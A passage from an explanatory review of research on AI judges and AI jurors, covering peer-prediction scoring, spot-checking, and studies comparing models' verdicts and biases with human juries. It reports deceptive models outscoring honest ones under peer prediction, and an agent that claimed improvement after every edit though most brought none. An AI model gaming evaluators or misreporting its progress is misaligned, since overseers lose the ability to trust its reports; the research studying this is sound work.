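Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why they become negative, which means that right answers scored lower on average than wrong ones. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

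The method also does not reliably favour honesty when most participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored below the honest ones, but when two or three models were deceptive, they scored above the honest ones. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Models can also be rewarded for sharing an honest mistake. If two models wrongly believe that the Concorde was on a test flight, each one's answer helps the expert predict the other's, so both earn a reward.

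Scores based on shared information may be more useful for resisting manipulation. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), AI judges matched human ratings best among the standard measures, but deliberate manipulation raised the scores they gave. Some scores based on shared information resisted every manipulation tested.

### Checking some of the answers

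Developers can avoid having to trust the other judges' reports by mixing in a few items with known answers. Suppose a judge found a flaw but knows that the other judge always says "right". Under the earlier reward scheme, lying earns it 0.28 more than honesty. If the developers instead score its report against the truth, also with a logarithmic rule, honesty earns 0.40 more. They would have to check about 41 percent of items to make honesty the better choice overall. But if they gave no reward on unchecked items, checking any share would be enough, because lying would no longer earn anything on the rest.

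This supports the conclusion of *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that "peer-prediction makes things worse" when some checks are possible. The calculation leaves out the effort of judging, and including it would require more frequent checks or larger rewards. It also assumes that judges can't tell which items are checks.

Checks can correct a total as well as motivate judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate of how often a model is right. In the simplest version, if a judge accepts a share a of all answers, including a share t of right ones and f of wrong ones, then

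share of right answers = (a − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers (t = 0.9) and 30 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.3). If it accepts 72 percent of all answers, then 70 percent of them are right. This estimate doesn't show which answers are right, and it fails if the judge's error rates are different on the unchecked answers.

Human audits can supply correct answers if the auditor can work them out. Miller and colleagues suggest sending an outside expert only to cases where the ratings look suspicious. This saves effort but would miss a shared error that looks like ordinary agreement. For questions that no auditor can answer, developers again have to extrapolate from easier ones.

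An AI judge given the relevant record may still not use it. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), judges with access to the original news articles gave an average score of 0.70 to summaries containing invented conspiracy theories and 0.23 to the human-written reference summaries. Measuring the result directly avoids this problem.

### An agent that always reports progress

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared such a check with self-evaluation and with a separate AI judge. An agent repeatedly edited a website to get more people to sign up, and a program simulated the visitors. The agent had no access to the simulation. After each edit, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep it:

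- The agent's own report that the edit was an improvement.
- A stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts.
- An external check that kept an edit only if simulated signups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs of six edits, starting from an average of 33 signups.

| Evaluator | Edits kept | Kept edits that reduced signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 18 of 18 | 10 | 77 |
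| Stronger model | 9 of 18 | 4 | 87 |
| External check | 8 of 18 | 0 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement after all 54 edits, but 56 percent of the edits brought none. The stronger model rejected three of eight real improvements. It also accepted, for example, a restyled page with a list of benefits because the page looked easier to use, but signups fell by 23. The external check's result of zero follows from its rule, so only the other two evaluators' errors are informative.

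On a second task, the page had to meet five written requirements, such as including an email field, that anyone could check by reading it. The stronger model accepted no useless edits, while half of the edits the agent approved were useless. The judge therefore seems to have struggled on the first task because it lacked information about visitors, not because it was generally unable to judge websites.

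The size of that difficulty depends on the simulation, which calculated signups from only four site features, using weights the judge couldn't know. Park and Choi reply that many plausible website changes also fail or do harm in real experiments. This makes the direction of the result believable, but three short runs per evaluator can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Relying on an external check also assumes that the check measures what people want. When the agent removed the step that verified a visitor's email address, signups rose and the check counted the change as an improvement. The stronger model rejected the edit because it would let in unverified signups, and the owner of a real website might well prefer that verdict.

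## How accurate are AI jurors beside human jurors?

To say whether AI jurors (language models asked to judge a case as a juror would) are more or less accurate than people, researchers first need to know how often human jurors are right. This is hard to measure because a court usually has no way to check its verdict against the facts.

Exonerations give the most direct evidence of jury errors. DNA tests after trial have shown that juries reached wrong verdicts even in death penalty cases. But exonerations can't give an overall error rate, because they happen only when somebody reopens the case and useful evidence has survived. They also rarely reveal wrongful acquittals. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2007) describes a method that works even if nobody ever learns the truth, and needs only a second opinion on each case, such as the judge's.

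### Two verdicts on the same trial

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared jury verdicts in 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s with the verdicts 555 American judges would have given. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005) with 318 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, asking the judges for their verdicts before the jury announced its own.

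| Outcome | 1950s trials (%) | 2000–01 trials (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64 | 62 |
| Both acquit | 14 | 13 |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19 | 19 |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3 | 6 |

Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of the older trials and 75 percent of the newer ones. Both figures count half of the hung juries, which reached no verdict, as convictions and half as acquittals. Leaving hung juries out raises the figures to 80 and 77 percent. Agreement varied by place, from 64 percent in Washington to 89 percent in Phoenix.

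Since judges and juries both convict most defendants, Spencer calculates that they would agree 62 percent of the time by chance alone.

### Why 78 percent agreement is not 78 percent accuracy

Judge and jury agree when they are both right, but also when they are both wrong. Suppose each is right with probability p and their errors are independent. Then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 0.78, p is about 0.874, so the jury is right in about 87 percent of cases. (The equation's other solution, 0.126, would mean that courts are nearly always wrong.) Both are right in 76.4 percent of cases, both are wrong in 1.6 percent, and exactly one is wrong in the other 22 percent. Since they are equally accurate, the jury is the one that is wrong in half of that 22 percent, which brings its total error rate to 11 + 1.6 = 12.6 percent.

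That is probably too high, because judge and jury are unlikely to err independently. They hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them both. If both were wrong in 10 percent of cases instead of 1.6, they could still agree 78 percent of the time, but each would be wrong in 21 percent of cases.

Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. In a part of Kalven and Zeisel's data that Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair later analyzed, judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 cases that the judge considered clear and in 307 of the 516 close ones. The formula gives an accuracy of 95 percent for the clear cases and 72 percent for the close ones, a weighted average of 85 percent. The formula gives 87 percent when applied to all the cases together.

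Leaving out hung juries, Spencer estimates that juries were right in 89 percent of the 1950s trials and 87 percent of the newer ones, and considers both estimates optimistic. They would also be too high if judges are more accurate than juries. A 10-point gap would lower them to 84 and 82 percent.

To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer fitted a statistical model to the newer trials, using the judges' and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. One version of the model gives these estimates for every 100 defendants:

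| Defendant | Jury convicts | Jury acquits |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 62 | 10 |
| Not guilty | 7 | 21 |

About one in ten convictions and about one in three acquittals are therefore wrong. Under the same model, judges are 88 percent accurate and juries 83 percent. Judges acquit fewer guilty defendants than juries do, but they convict 37 percent of innocent defendants, compared with 25 percent for juries.

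These figures are rough because they come from 290 trials at four courts that were not chosen to represent the country, and the estimated share of innocent defendants convicted has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The model also doesn't account for cases in which strong but misleading evidence leads both judge and jury to the wrong verdict. Still, an accuracy between 80 and 90 percent is the best available benchmark for human juries, though it is probably slightly too high.

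### Three targets

An AI juror can be accurate in three different senses:

- **Predicting human verdicts:** it decides as people would.
- **Applying the law:** it reaches the verdict that the law requires on the evidence presented.
- **Finding the facts:** its verdict matches what really happened.

Suppose a man did rob a shop, but the only evidence is a shaky identification, and a jury convicts him anyway. An AI juror that also convicts has predicted the jury's verdict and got the facts right, but it has misapplied the law, because the evidence didn't prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Spencer calls getting the facts right "omniscient" accuracy and applying the law correctly "procedural" accuracy, and gives the same estimate for both.

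Part of the disagreement between judges and juries is about how much proof a conviction requires, more than about the facts. In cases where judges rated the evidence as middling, they would have convicted 35 defendants whom the jury acquitted and acquitted 10 whom the jury convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries need stronger evidence to convict than judges do. But they also cite a 1971 survey that suggests the opposite, in which judges on average put "beyond reasonable doubt" at a probability of 89 percent and jurors at 79 percent.

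Most studies of AI jurors test how well models predict human verdicts. For example, *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts with people's and found the models less likely to convict. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) comes closer to testing how models apply the law, because it examined whether GPT-4o would follow precedent in a simulated appeal.

A model can't both match ordinary people's judgments and follow the law when the two disagree. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) used simulated participants to repeat three earlier experiments and found that leading models reproduced some lay judgments that depart from legal doctrine. Like ordinary consumers, the models rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. This is useful for predicting what consumers think, but it could be a fault in a model that has to decide whether the fees are lawful.

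Testing many cases doesn't help with the third target if nobody knows the right answers. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge 500 invented criminal cases. The cases were meant to be arguable, so the results show what sways the models but not how often the models are right.

### Predicting one juror's rating

*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) has the most detailed comparison with human jurors. Its participants were about 1,200 American adults eligible for federal jury service, balanced by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. They imagined a joint trial of two men, George and William, for armed robbery. George had confessed to the police, and participants were told to believe him.

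Each participant read one of four versions of the confession. In three of them, George said he committed the robbery with "William", with "the other person", or with "[blank]", where the name had been removed. In the fourth, George described a conversation on the way to the crime, and William himself testified that he was in the car. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how much more likely they were to find William guilty because of the confession.

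Harrington and Stillwell first asked AI models to invent the jurors. The models often refused, or invented people such as a 102-year-old marine biologist who was also a DJ. One juror was Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*. So for the main test, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the profiles of the real participants. They told the model in the prompt that it was a "Federal Jury Simulator" that predicts how evidence appears to jurors. The prompt also included one participant's sex, ethnicity, political affiliation, income and education, a description of the same case, and a request for a score and a one-sentence explanation.

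| Source of the rating | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |
| Human average | 2.03 | 0 |

The error is the distance between the model's rating and the matching participant's. A negative bias means the model rated the confession as less incriminating than people did.

Harrington and Stillwell conclude that AI can't yet replace human jurors, and that even GPT-4.1 is less consistent than people. The second conclusion rests on a misreading of the last row. The 2.03 is how far participants' ratings were from the human average, so someone who already knew that average and guessed it every time would have the same error. No participant tried to predict another's rating. If the ratings follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, two randomly chosen participants would differ by about 2.9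 points (2.03 × √2). By that standard, GPT-4.1 predicted a participant's rating better than another participant's rating would have, Gemini did about as well, and Claude did worse.

Claude's bias came almost entirely from the two versions that hid William's name. People gave those confessions about 6 out of 10 on average, presumably because William was the only other defendant. Claude gave them about 2, often explaining that George hadn't named anyone. On the other two versions, its average was close to the human one. So Claude predicted people's ratings poorly when the evidence was indirect. The experiment doesn't show whether people were right, in law or in fact, to give a blank so much weight.

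The errors varied less between groups of participants than between models:

| Participants | Number | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 600 | 2.61 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| Men | 584 | 2.44 | 3.45 | 2.86 |
| White | 705 | 2.53 | 3.37 | 2.87 |
| Black | 178 | 2.56 | 3.43 | 2.97 |
| Asian | 124 | 2.44 | 3.59 | 2.99 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 113 | 2.65 | 3.13 | 3.28 |
| Democrats | 401 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 2.92 |
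| Republicans | 377 | 2.37 | 3.40 | 2.91 |
| Income below $25,000 | 138 | 2.54 | 3.69 | 2.73 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 373 | 2.53 | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| High school diploma | 158 | 2.60 | 3.49 | 2.90 |
| Graduate degree | 235 | 2.70 | 3.10 | 3.16 |

According to the paper's introduction, some models did worse at simulating poorer, less educated and minority jurors. Claude's figures for income and education match this, but Gemini's show the opposite, and Claude's error was smaller for Hispanic participants than for white ones. With groups this small, a gap of 0.3 or 0.4 points could also be due to chance.

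The models' ratings varied too little between profiles. When George named William, GPT-4.1 gave a 9 to all 46 Black jurors, all 33 with only a high school diploma and all 64 in one income bracket. Harrington and Stillwell interpret this as a sign that identity determined the score. A simpler explanation is that the model gave nearly every profile a 9.

The researchers also trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the participants' answers, and its ratings moved much closer to the human ones. But they hadn't yet set aside data for testing, so the improvement may not carry over to new jurors or new cases. Even a perfect score on this task would reflect judgments of only one piece of evidence. The participants heard no other witnesses, never deliberated and gave no verdict.

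### What counts as reasonable

Jurors often have to decide whether someone behaved reasonably, such as whether a shop took too long to clean up a spill. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 500 people and 26 AI models. Each question asked for a number, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the "reasonable" amount and the rest gave the "ideal" one. The main comparison uses the first group. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Each model answered every question 20 times.

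The models' answers differed detectably from people's on 23 of the 25 questions. The exceptions were how late a building project may run and how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before somebody reports them. With samples this large, though, even a small difference is detectable, so Patel and colleagues also measure its size:

P = P(model's answer is higher) + ½ × P(the answers are equal)

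P compares a randomly chosen model answer with a randomly chosen human one, and 0.5 means neither tends to be higher. P was between 0.2 and 0.8 on 21 questions, which supports the paper's conclusion that models broadly track human judgments. The table shows some of the larger differences between the median model and human answers.

| Question | People | Models | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 | 0.94 |
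| Weeks a defendant may wait for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 0.79 |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 | 0.78 |
| Share of profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 0.17 |

Patel and colleagues write that no typical model answer was "wildly divergent" from the human one, although 90 days is nine times as long as 10. They also note that these differences favour governments and companies, though they didn't design the questions to test for that. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated people.

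US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, so on the detention question the models may have recalled this rule while people gave their own sense of fairness. If so, the models failed to predict lay opinion but did not necessarily get the law wrong.

The models also agreed with one another far more than people did. Nearly all of them gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, and most gave $50 for a demonstration permit, while people's answers varied widely. Some of this uniformity comes from the study's design, because the models had no personal profiles and each answered the same prompt repeatedly. But uniformity would still matter on a jury, because Condorcet's theorem requires jurors to err independently.

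### Three AI jurors and one robbery

On October 24, 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case. Henry Justus, a Black 17-year-old, was accused of helping to rob a white 15-year-old at school. Another student had demanded the money while Justus stood nearby. The prosecution said he had boxed the victim in, but Justus said he hadn't moved and knew nothing about a robbery. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses, and the models received a transcript as the trial went on.

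ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok was "torn". After several rounds of deliberation, all three voted not guilty, because standing there didn't prove that Justus shared the intent to rob. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial, then revealed the outcome of the real juvenile case he had based it on. He had defended the teenager, whom a judge quickly found guilty, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

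The models and the judge didn't decide the same case, so their disagreement doesn't show that either was wrong. The judge saw real witnesses, while the models read students' words in a fictionalized version. The judge's verdict also can't be treated as the correct answer, because nobody outside the case knows for certain what the teenager intended. An appeals court normally reviews whether the trial was lawful and the evidence sufficient, without deciding the facts again.

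A human jury might have acquitted too. In both the 1950s trials and the newer ones, juries acquitted about 23 percent of the defendants the judge would have convicted. UNC School of Law contrasts the acquittal with "consistent human convictions", but only one judge is known to have tried the case.

Even if we knew the acquittal was correct, it would be weak evidence that the models judge accurately. A panel that is right 90 percent of the time is only 1.8 times as likely to get a given case right as one that tosses a coin (0.9 / 0.5). The models also began divided and heard the case only once, so another run might have ended differently.

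The mock trial is more informative about how the models applied the law. They discussed the right question, whether the evidence proved shared intent beyond reasonable doubt. But Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial afterwards, pointed out that models reporting a confidence of about 0.55 called themselves undecided. If 0.55 meant a 55 percent chance of guilt, the standard of proof would require them to vote not guilty.

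### Cases with a known answer

None of these studies tests whether AI jurors get the facts right. The closest comparison is an experiment outside the courtroom by Carro and colleagues, in which the larger models already knew far more of the answers than people did. But a model could not learn from training what a particular teenager intended in a school hallway.

Exonerations could provide criminal cases whose answers are known, but a model may have read how the famous ones ended. To avoid that problem, researchers could film a mock theft, question witnesses who don't know the truth, and give the same testimony to people and models. The researchers would know who was right, although a staged theft lacks the pressures of a real trial.

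Spencer notes that some statistical methods can allow for errors that judge and jury share, but that they need a third rater. In real trials, an AI model that read the full transcript could be that rater. Its agreement with the jury would not measure its accuracy, just as the judge's agreement with the jury does not measure the judge's. The method would also still have to allow for false testimony that misleads all three.

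## Do AI jurors have the same biases as human jurors?

Researchers can test jurors for bias without knowing who is guilty. They write two versions of a case that differ in one feature that should not affect the verdict, such as the defendant's race, and keep all the evidence the same. Then they measure the shift in verdicts:

shift = P(guilty | version A) − P(guilty | version B)

Giving both versions to people and to models shows whether the feature changes their verdicts by the same amount and in the same direction. Suppose people convict 55 percent of White defendants and 50 percent of Black defendants, while a model convicts 25 percent and 20 percent. The model is much more lenient, but the conviction rate is 5 percentage points higher for White defendants in both cases, so by this measure people and the model are equally biased.

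### Higher guilt ratings, fewer convictions

Sun and colleagues used AI models to repeat an experiment that Fraser and colleagues had run on people in 2023. The jurors read an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial. The defendant was Black or White and worked as a landscaper or a dentist. He had one accuser or five, and the report came 5, 20 or 35 years after the alleged assault. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged all 24 versions 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses.

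On average, the models rated the probability of guilt higher than people did (63.56 versus 58.82 out of 100), but they returned guilty verdicts less often (21 percent of the time versus 49 percent).

A juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty should still acquit if the probability falls short of the standard of proof. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, we can estimate the rating above which each group convicted. The models' ratings had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so their conviction rate of 21 percent implies a threshold of about 74. People's ratings varied much more, with standard deviations of 22 to 32, and their conviction rate implies a threshold of about 59. Sun and colleagues also conclude that the models required more proof than people did.

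The narrow spread of the models' ratings had a smaller effect. If people had also used 74 as their threshold for conviction, they would still have convicted about 29 percent of the time, because they gave more very high ratings than the models did.

Conviction rates also differed greatly between models. Claude almost never convicted, so for the average to be 21 percent, the other two must have convicted about 30 percent of the time. The paper's text reports no significant difference between the models' verdicts, but its detailed results put Claude's odds of convicting at roughly a fiftieth of o1's.

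The next table shows how each feature changed the models' odds of convicting, meaning the number of guilty verdicts divided by the number of not guilty ones.

| Feature | Change in models' odds | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| White defendant instead of Black | × 1.58 | same direction |
| Five accusers instead of one | × 18.16 | same direction |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | × 1.25 | no robust effect |
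| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | × 1.60 | no robust effect |

At the models' overall conviction rate, the first row corresponds to convicting about 24 percent of White defendants and 18 percent of Black defendants. The second row corresponds to convicting about 39 percent of defendants with five accusers and 3 percent of those with one.

Only the first and third features are clearly irrelevant. Five independent accusations against the same man make his guilt more likely, although courts often restrict such evidence because jurors may give it too much weight. Memories also fade, so a juror could reasonably trust an account more after 5 years than after 35. The models may have overreacted to both features, but the shift alone doesn't prove that.

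In an earlier pilot with GPT-4o and Claude, the bias against White defendants was weaker in the models than in people. The bias may also depend on the crime. Before giving a verdict, the models rated White defendants as more typical sex offenders, which accounted for part of the effect. For a crime with a different stereotype, the bias could reverse. It can also change when race is only implied. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which models were more likely to convict defendants who spoke African American English, even though the prompts didn't mention race.

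The direction of the occupation bias depended on how the researchers asked the question. When the models judged one defendant at a time, they convicted dentists slightly more often than landscapers. When o1 saw both versions together and had to pick the defendant more likely to be guilty, it chose the landscaper every time. Claude mostly refused to choose. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

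### Sympathy for the defendant

In one experiment, GPT-4o seemed to lack a bias that professional judges had. Posner and Saran gave it a case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier tested on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a military leader appealed his conviction for aiding war crimes. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the court and showed no remorse. The researchers also varied the precedent, an earlier decision on the same legal question, so that it supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. GPT-4o judged each of the four combinations 25 times.

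| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges upholding (%) | Students upholding (%) | GPT-4o upholding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | conviction | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Unsympathetic | conviction | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Sympathetic | overturning it | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Unsympathetic | overturning it | 88 | 61 | 72 |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction 22 points less often when the precedent supported overturning it, and how sympathetic the defendant was made no significant difference. Precedent had no significant effect on the human judges' decisions, but they upheld the conviction much more often when the defendant was unsympathetic. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

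But the evidence that sympathy swayed the judges is thin. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first row, where six of ten judges voted to overturn the conviction. Only eight of the 31 judges in the experiment voted to overturn it, and three of those eight gave reasons that supported upholding it, so they may have picked the wrong option by mistake. At least one of those three must have been among the six in the first row. If all three were, correcting their votes would raise the first figure from 40 to 70 percent.

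Posner and Saran repeated the test with newer models, usually at two temperature settings, and the results varied:

- Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy at either setting.
- Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings.
- GPT-4.1 favoured him at one setting only.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one setting and showed no effect at the other.

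The paper suggests that sympathy had no effect on GPT-4o because the longest documents had to be summarized for it, and the summaries may have left out the details about his character. That seems unlikely, since those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the models probably just differ in how they respond to sympathy.

Instructions didn't make GPT-4o decide cases more like the human judges. When the researchers told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should consider sympathy too, its verdicts still did not depend on the defendant's character, but they stopped depending on precedent.

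Posner and Saran doubt that ignoring sympathy makes GPT-4o a better judge, because it judged much as the students did, and few people think students are better judges than professionals. But professionals could be better overall and still be wrong to let a defendant's manner affect a legal question. The paper's stronger argument is that judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad outcome, which a model that always applies the rule can't do.

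### Victims and prestige

Jurors may also favour victims or be impressed by a famous employer or university. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models on short invented cases and compared the shifts in their judgments with those earlier studies found in people. The models were two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

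| Comparison | Shift in people | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rating of a victim compared with a non-victim (9-point scale) | +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| Damages against a prestigious company compared with an ordinary one | 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3 times as high |
| Sentence for a doctor compared with a receptionist | +8 months | −3 to +13 months |
| Likelihood of a death sentence when the defence's expert comes from a state university instead of Yale (10-point scale) | +1.5 | +0.1 to +0.6 |

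In the first test, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The damage is not evidence about the student's character, but on average it improved the models' judgments of her more than it improved people's. The other three tests suggest that prestige influenced most of the models less than it influenced people.

These comparisons are rough. The human figure for companies comes from an analysis of discrimination cases, while the models judged one invented lawsuit. Each model's result is an average of about ten answers, and Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A doctor who steals from patients also abuses a position of trust, so a longer sentence may not be a bias.

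Liu also reports that the models did not give a lower rating to a sexual assault victim who had first consented and then asked the attacker to stop. People in an earlier study rated such a victim 0.9 points lower than one who had never consented. This would be an important improvement, but only the two versions of ChatGPT answered both questions, and they gave both victims 9 out of 9. They may not have this bias, or the scale may have been too short to show it.

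### When defendants speak for themselves

Jurors should consider a defendant's statement, so changing their verdict after hearing it is not necessarily a bias. But a defendant who speaks usually hopes for a lighter verdict, and in Wu's experiment most models became harsher.

The 500 cases came with statements in which the defendants justified their actions, expressed remorse or appealed to the jurors' emotions. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and statements, and a practising lawyer checked them. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and judged each case with and without the statement. A legal expert had ranked the possible verdicts from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime).

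The statements left 68 to 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average, they made verdicts harsher for 15 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harsher verdict in 13.7 percent of cases and a milder one in 7.9 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash gave a harsher verdict in 5.3 percent and a milder one in 15 percent. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Some of the changes may be random, since a model can change its verdict when it judges the same case again.

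Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases, and they responded much as the models did:

| Juror | Milder after statement (%) | Harsher (%) | Unchanged (%) | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.3 | 16.5 | 70.2 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.3 | 15.2 | 74.5 | +0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.7 | 17.2 | 76.2 | +0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.2 | 5.5 | 78.3 | −0.50 |

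On these cases, 12 of the 20 models increased in harshness more than people did. The comparison shows that a statement can backfire with both human and AI jurors, but it included only twelve people, which is too few to show that statements backfire more with AI jurors.

Wu also found that simulated conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones. Most models were more lenient after a statement if the defendant's background matched the juror's political views. Some simulated jurors cited their own lives in their reasons, such as one who trusted the defendant "as a father and small-business owner". These results agree with some research on human juries, but the instructions told each model that its character's background might affect its decision. The models may therefore have been imitating known human prejudices. The human participants' responses couldn't settle this, because nearly all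 the participants described themselves as politically moderate.

### When one side has the better advocate

A judge should listen to legal arguments, but a side should not win just because its lawyer is more skilful. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the advocate affects AI judges' decisions. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, so that competent lawyers could defend either side. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then read one argument from each side and chose a winner.

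Since every advocate argued for both sides equally often on average, the merits of the cases should cancel out. A judge that cared only about the merits would let each advocate win half the time. The researchers therefore measure how far the results depart from half:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is 50/200, or 0.25, out of a maximum of 0.5.

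Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. With roughly 100 cases per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 by chance, but every judge scored significantly above chance.

A low score can mean that a judge has its own view of the case or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis had the judges decide without any arguments and then gave them a single argument for the opposite side.

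| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair (%) | Judge switches after a one-sided argument (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning | 90 | 76 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 82 |

GPT-5 nano appears to be the most independent judge in the first column, probably because it couldn't tell which advocate was better. It usually accepted an argument when given only one side, and it changed 58 percent of its verdicts when the order of the parties was reversed. Claude and GPT-5.1 rarely accepted a one-sided argument, so their lower scores more likely reflect independent judgment.

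Claude was much easier to persuade in conversation. When the prompt included Claude's earlier decision followed by a user's argument against it, Claude switched 55 percent of the time instead of 11 percent. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users. Having two opposing advocates largely removes that problem, because the judge can't agree with both.

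The content of the arguments seems to matter as well as the style. When two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other and only one had a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy won 56 to 68 percent of the time across four judges. GPT-5.1 gained less from the summary, perhaps because it could already produce most of the arguments without it.

No human judges decided these cases, so we don't know whether a better advocate would sway them more or less than AI judges. Two law graduates compared the quality of 180 pairs of arguments, but they agreed on only 100. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest, so the AI judges must have responded to something the graduates didn't consider important.

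### Sixty-five attributes in real cases

Most of these experiments change a few features of invented cases, but Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, changed 65 features of real ones. They produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by altering details such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the trial was broadcast. They left out crimes for which a detail could be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen models then chose a sentence for each version, and the researchers compared the sentences across versions of the same judgment.

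The researchers tested 96 possible changes. Even if none of them had any effect, about ten would pass a significance test with a 10 percent threshold by chance, so they checked whether each model had more significant results than chance could explain. In the main test, 14 of the 15 models did. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models.

When a feature affected the models' sentencing, the bias mostly matched what earlier research had found in human courts. The models gave shorter sentences to women than to men, and longer sentences to people legally registered as rural residents, whom Chinese courts have also tended to punish more heavily. But the models also responded to details that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation, so court records can't be the only source of their biases.

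One of the strongest effects came from the level of the court. Higher courts usually handle more serious crimes, so a model may infer from a higher court that the crime was worse than described. That inference is wrong here, because the researchers changed only the court, but would often be right in real cases.

Newer and larger models were no fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones had a larger number of statistically significant biases, and Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn the courts' prejudices along with their sentencing habits. Another possible reason is that a bias, such as a two-month difference between men's and women's sentences, is harder to detect when a model's sentences vary widely for no reason. When the researchers raised the temperature, the models became less consistent and showed fewer significant biases, which fits this explanation.

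Even the more accurate models may have been poor guides to real sentencing, since the models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering.

### Shared, reduced, enlarged or reversed

The table sorts the main findings by how the models compared with people.

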